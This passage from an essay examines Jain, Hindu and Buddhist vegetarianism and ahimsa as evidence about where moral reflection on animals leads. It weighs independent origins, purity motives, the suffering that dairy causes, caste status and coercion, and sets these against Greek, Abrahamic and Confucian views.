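The strongest reason to take these traditions seriously is that they extended moral concern to animals so early. Nobody in ancient India had studied a crab's nerves, and hardly anyone was rich. If concern for animals depended on modern science or cheap substitutes, it should not have appeared there. Substitutes may have helped a little, since Indians had lentils and milk, and the poor could rarely afford meat anyway. But the Brahmins gave up meat they had been entitled to as a share of the sacrifices.

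The rules have also lasted. Jains seem to have stayed close to one extreme for over two thousand years, which would be unlikely if moral views drifted at random. However, they have not kept to the rules by each thinking the matter through afresh. Natrajan and Jacob suggest that religious teaching, a clergy and marriage within the community help keep Jains vegetarian. Jains are also few, perhaps one Indian in three hundred.

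Jainism, Buddhism and Hinduism developed their ideas of nonviolence toward animals in contact with one another. Mahavira and the Buddha belonged to the same movement of wandering ascetics, and Brahmins argued with both. Each group borrowed from the others or defined itself against them, so their agreement is not much better evidence than the view of one tradition would be.

Avoiding meat on principle may have arisen independently of India in ancient Greece and southern Italy. Followers of Pythagoras avoided meat from about the sixth century BCE, and no one has shown that they got the idea from India. But they also believed in rebirth, and their way of life died out after a few centuries. In the third century CE, the philosopher Porphyry defended vegetarianism with arguments about animals' reason and feelings that did not depend on rebirth, but he persuaded few people. So there may be two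 independent cases, but both involved a belief in rebirth, which better information might not support.

Vegetarianism seems able to persist without belief in reincarnation. Pew also found that only about 40% of Hindus, and a minority of Jains, believe in it. Some of those who don't may be vegetarian because they accept the argument about pain in the *Acaranga Sutra*. Others may eat what their parents ate or feel disgust at meat, and these habits are no more evidence of where reflection would lead than a Western taste for bacon is.

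### Purity, milk and wild animals

Many of the reasons these traditions give are about the person who might do the harm. Jains traditionally think of karma as fine matter that sticks to the soul, so a monk who watches where he steps is also keeping his own soul clean. Manu's threat that the goat will eat the man who ate it appeals to fear. These reasons are closer to Kant's worry about how cruelty affects the cruel person than to concern for the goat. The traditions also give reasons based on concern for the animals, such as loving them like an only child, and most believers are probably moved by both kinds.

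Someone who mainly wants to avoid killing can tolerate a lot of suffering. Most Indian vegetarians drink milk. Cows give milk only after calving, and now that tractors do the ploughing, farmers have little use for the half of calves that are male. Many Indian states ban cow slaughter, so farmers often neglect or abandon old cows and male calves, or sell them to illegal traders. Buffaloes, which lack the cow's sacred status, produce nearly half of India's milk, and India is among the world's largest exporters of their meat. Hindus who avoid beef but eat chicken may cause more animals to suffer than if they ate beef but avoided chicken.

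Some Jains have started to argue that ahimsa also requires giving up milk, now that they know how dairies work. They are applying the same principle to new information, much as idealized reflection is supposed to do. So far, most other Jains have not followed them.

Ahimsa gives less guidance about a starving deer, since nobody is killing it. The shelters show that many Jains think they should help animals as well as leave them alone, but others disagree. Acharya Bhikshu, who founded the Terapanth sect in the eighteenth century, taught that rescuing an animal is a worldly kindness and earns no spiritual merit, since the rescued animal will go on to harm other beings. A rescued cat, for example, will kill more mice. By contrast, the Kural, a collection of Tamil moral couplets perhaps 1,500 years old, describes the good path in its chapter *Non-Killing* as the one on which people consider how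 to save even the smallest creature.

### Status and force

Vegetarianism has long been a sign of rank in India. The sociologist M. N. Srinivas described how lower castes adopted it and other Brahmin customs to raise their standing. In the Pew survey, 53% of upper-caste Hindus were vegetarian, compared with 40% of those from lower castes and tribes. A third survey used by Natrajan and Jacob suggests that only about two-thirds of Brahmins are vegetarian.

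Many Hindus consider avoiding beef essential to being Hindu. In the same survey, 72% of Hindus said that a person who eats beef cannot be a Hindu, while only 49% said the same of someone who does not believe in God, according to a shorter Pew Research Center article. Some people enforce this rule violently. In 2002, a mob at Jhajjar, near Delhi, killed five Dalits (members of castes once called untouchable) who were accused of slaughtering a cow. Outlook India reprinted Ambedkar's chapter in connection with the killings. Natrajan and Jacob also describe vigilantes who attack people over beef.

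Giving up beef for fear of being killed by one's neighbours is not evidence of moral reflection about cows. Force does not explain the whole tradition, because Jains have rarely had the power to coerce anyone. But where rulers and dominant castes did impose rules against killing or eating animals, the number of people who follow them overstates how many were persuaded. In countries where refusing the Sunday roast offends the family, the number of people who eat meat likewise overstates how many are persuaded that it is acceptable.

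### Traditions that went another way

Other long traditions of moral thought have permitted people to eat animals. Jewish, Christian and Muslim scholars debated mercy to animals for centuries and produced rules on slaughter and on resting working animals, but most believed that God had allowed people to eat meat. Aristotle thought that animals exist for the sake of humans. His pupil Theophrastus argued that animals are akin to us and that sacrificing them is unjust, but Aristotle's view had far more influence on later Europeans. Like the Jains, all these scholars had other beliefs that better information might overturn, so it's hard to say whose conclusions would survive reflection. Judging by the world's religions alone, weak concern for animals seems to be the more common result.

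The Confucian thinker Mencius, who lived in China in the fourth century BCE, came close to this question but did not pursue it. King Xuan of Qi had seen a man leading an ox to be sacrificed, could not bear its frightened look, and told him to use a sheep instead. The king's subjects thought he was being stingy. Mencius told the king that he had acted out of real kindness, and had spared the ox because he had seen it but not the sheep. He added that this is why a gentleman keeps away from the kitchen. A king who could picture both animals equally vividly, as Firth's ideal observer can, could not have spared his feelings by switching to the sheep. He would have had to give up the sacrifice or go ahead with it knowing what it was like for the ox.
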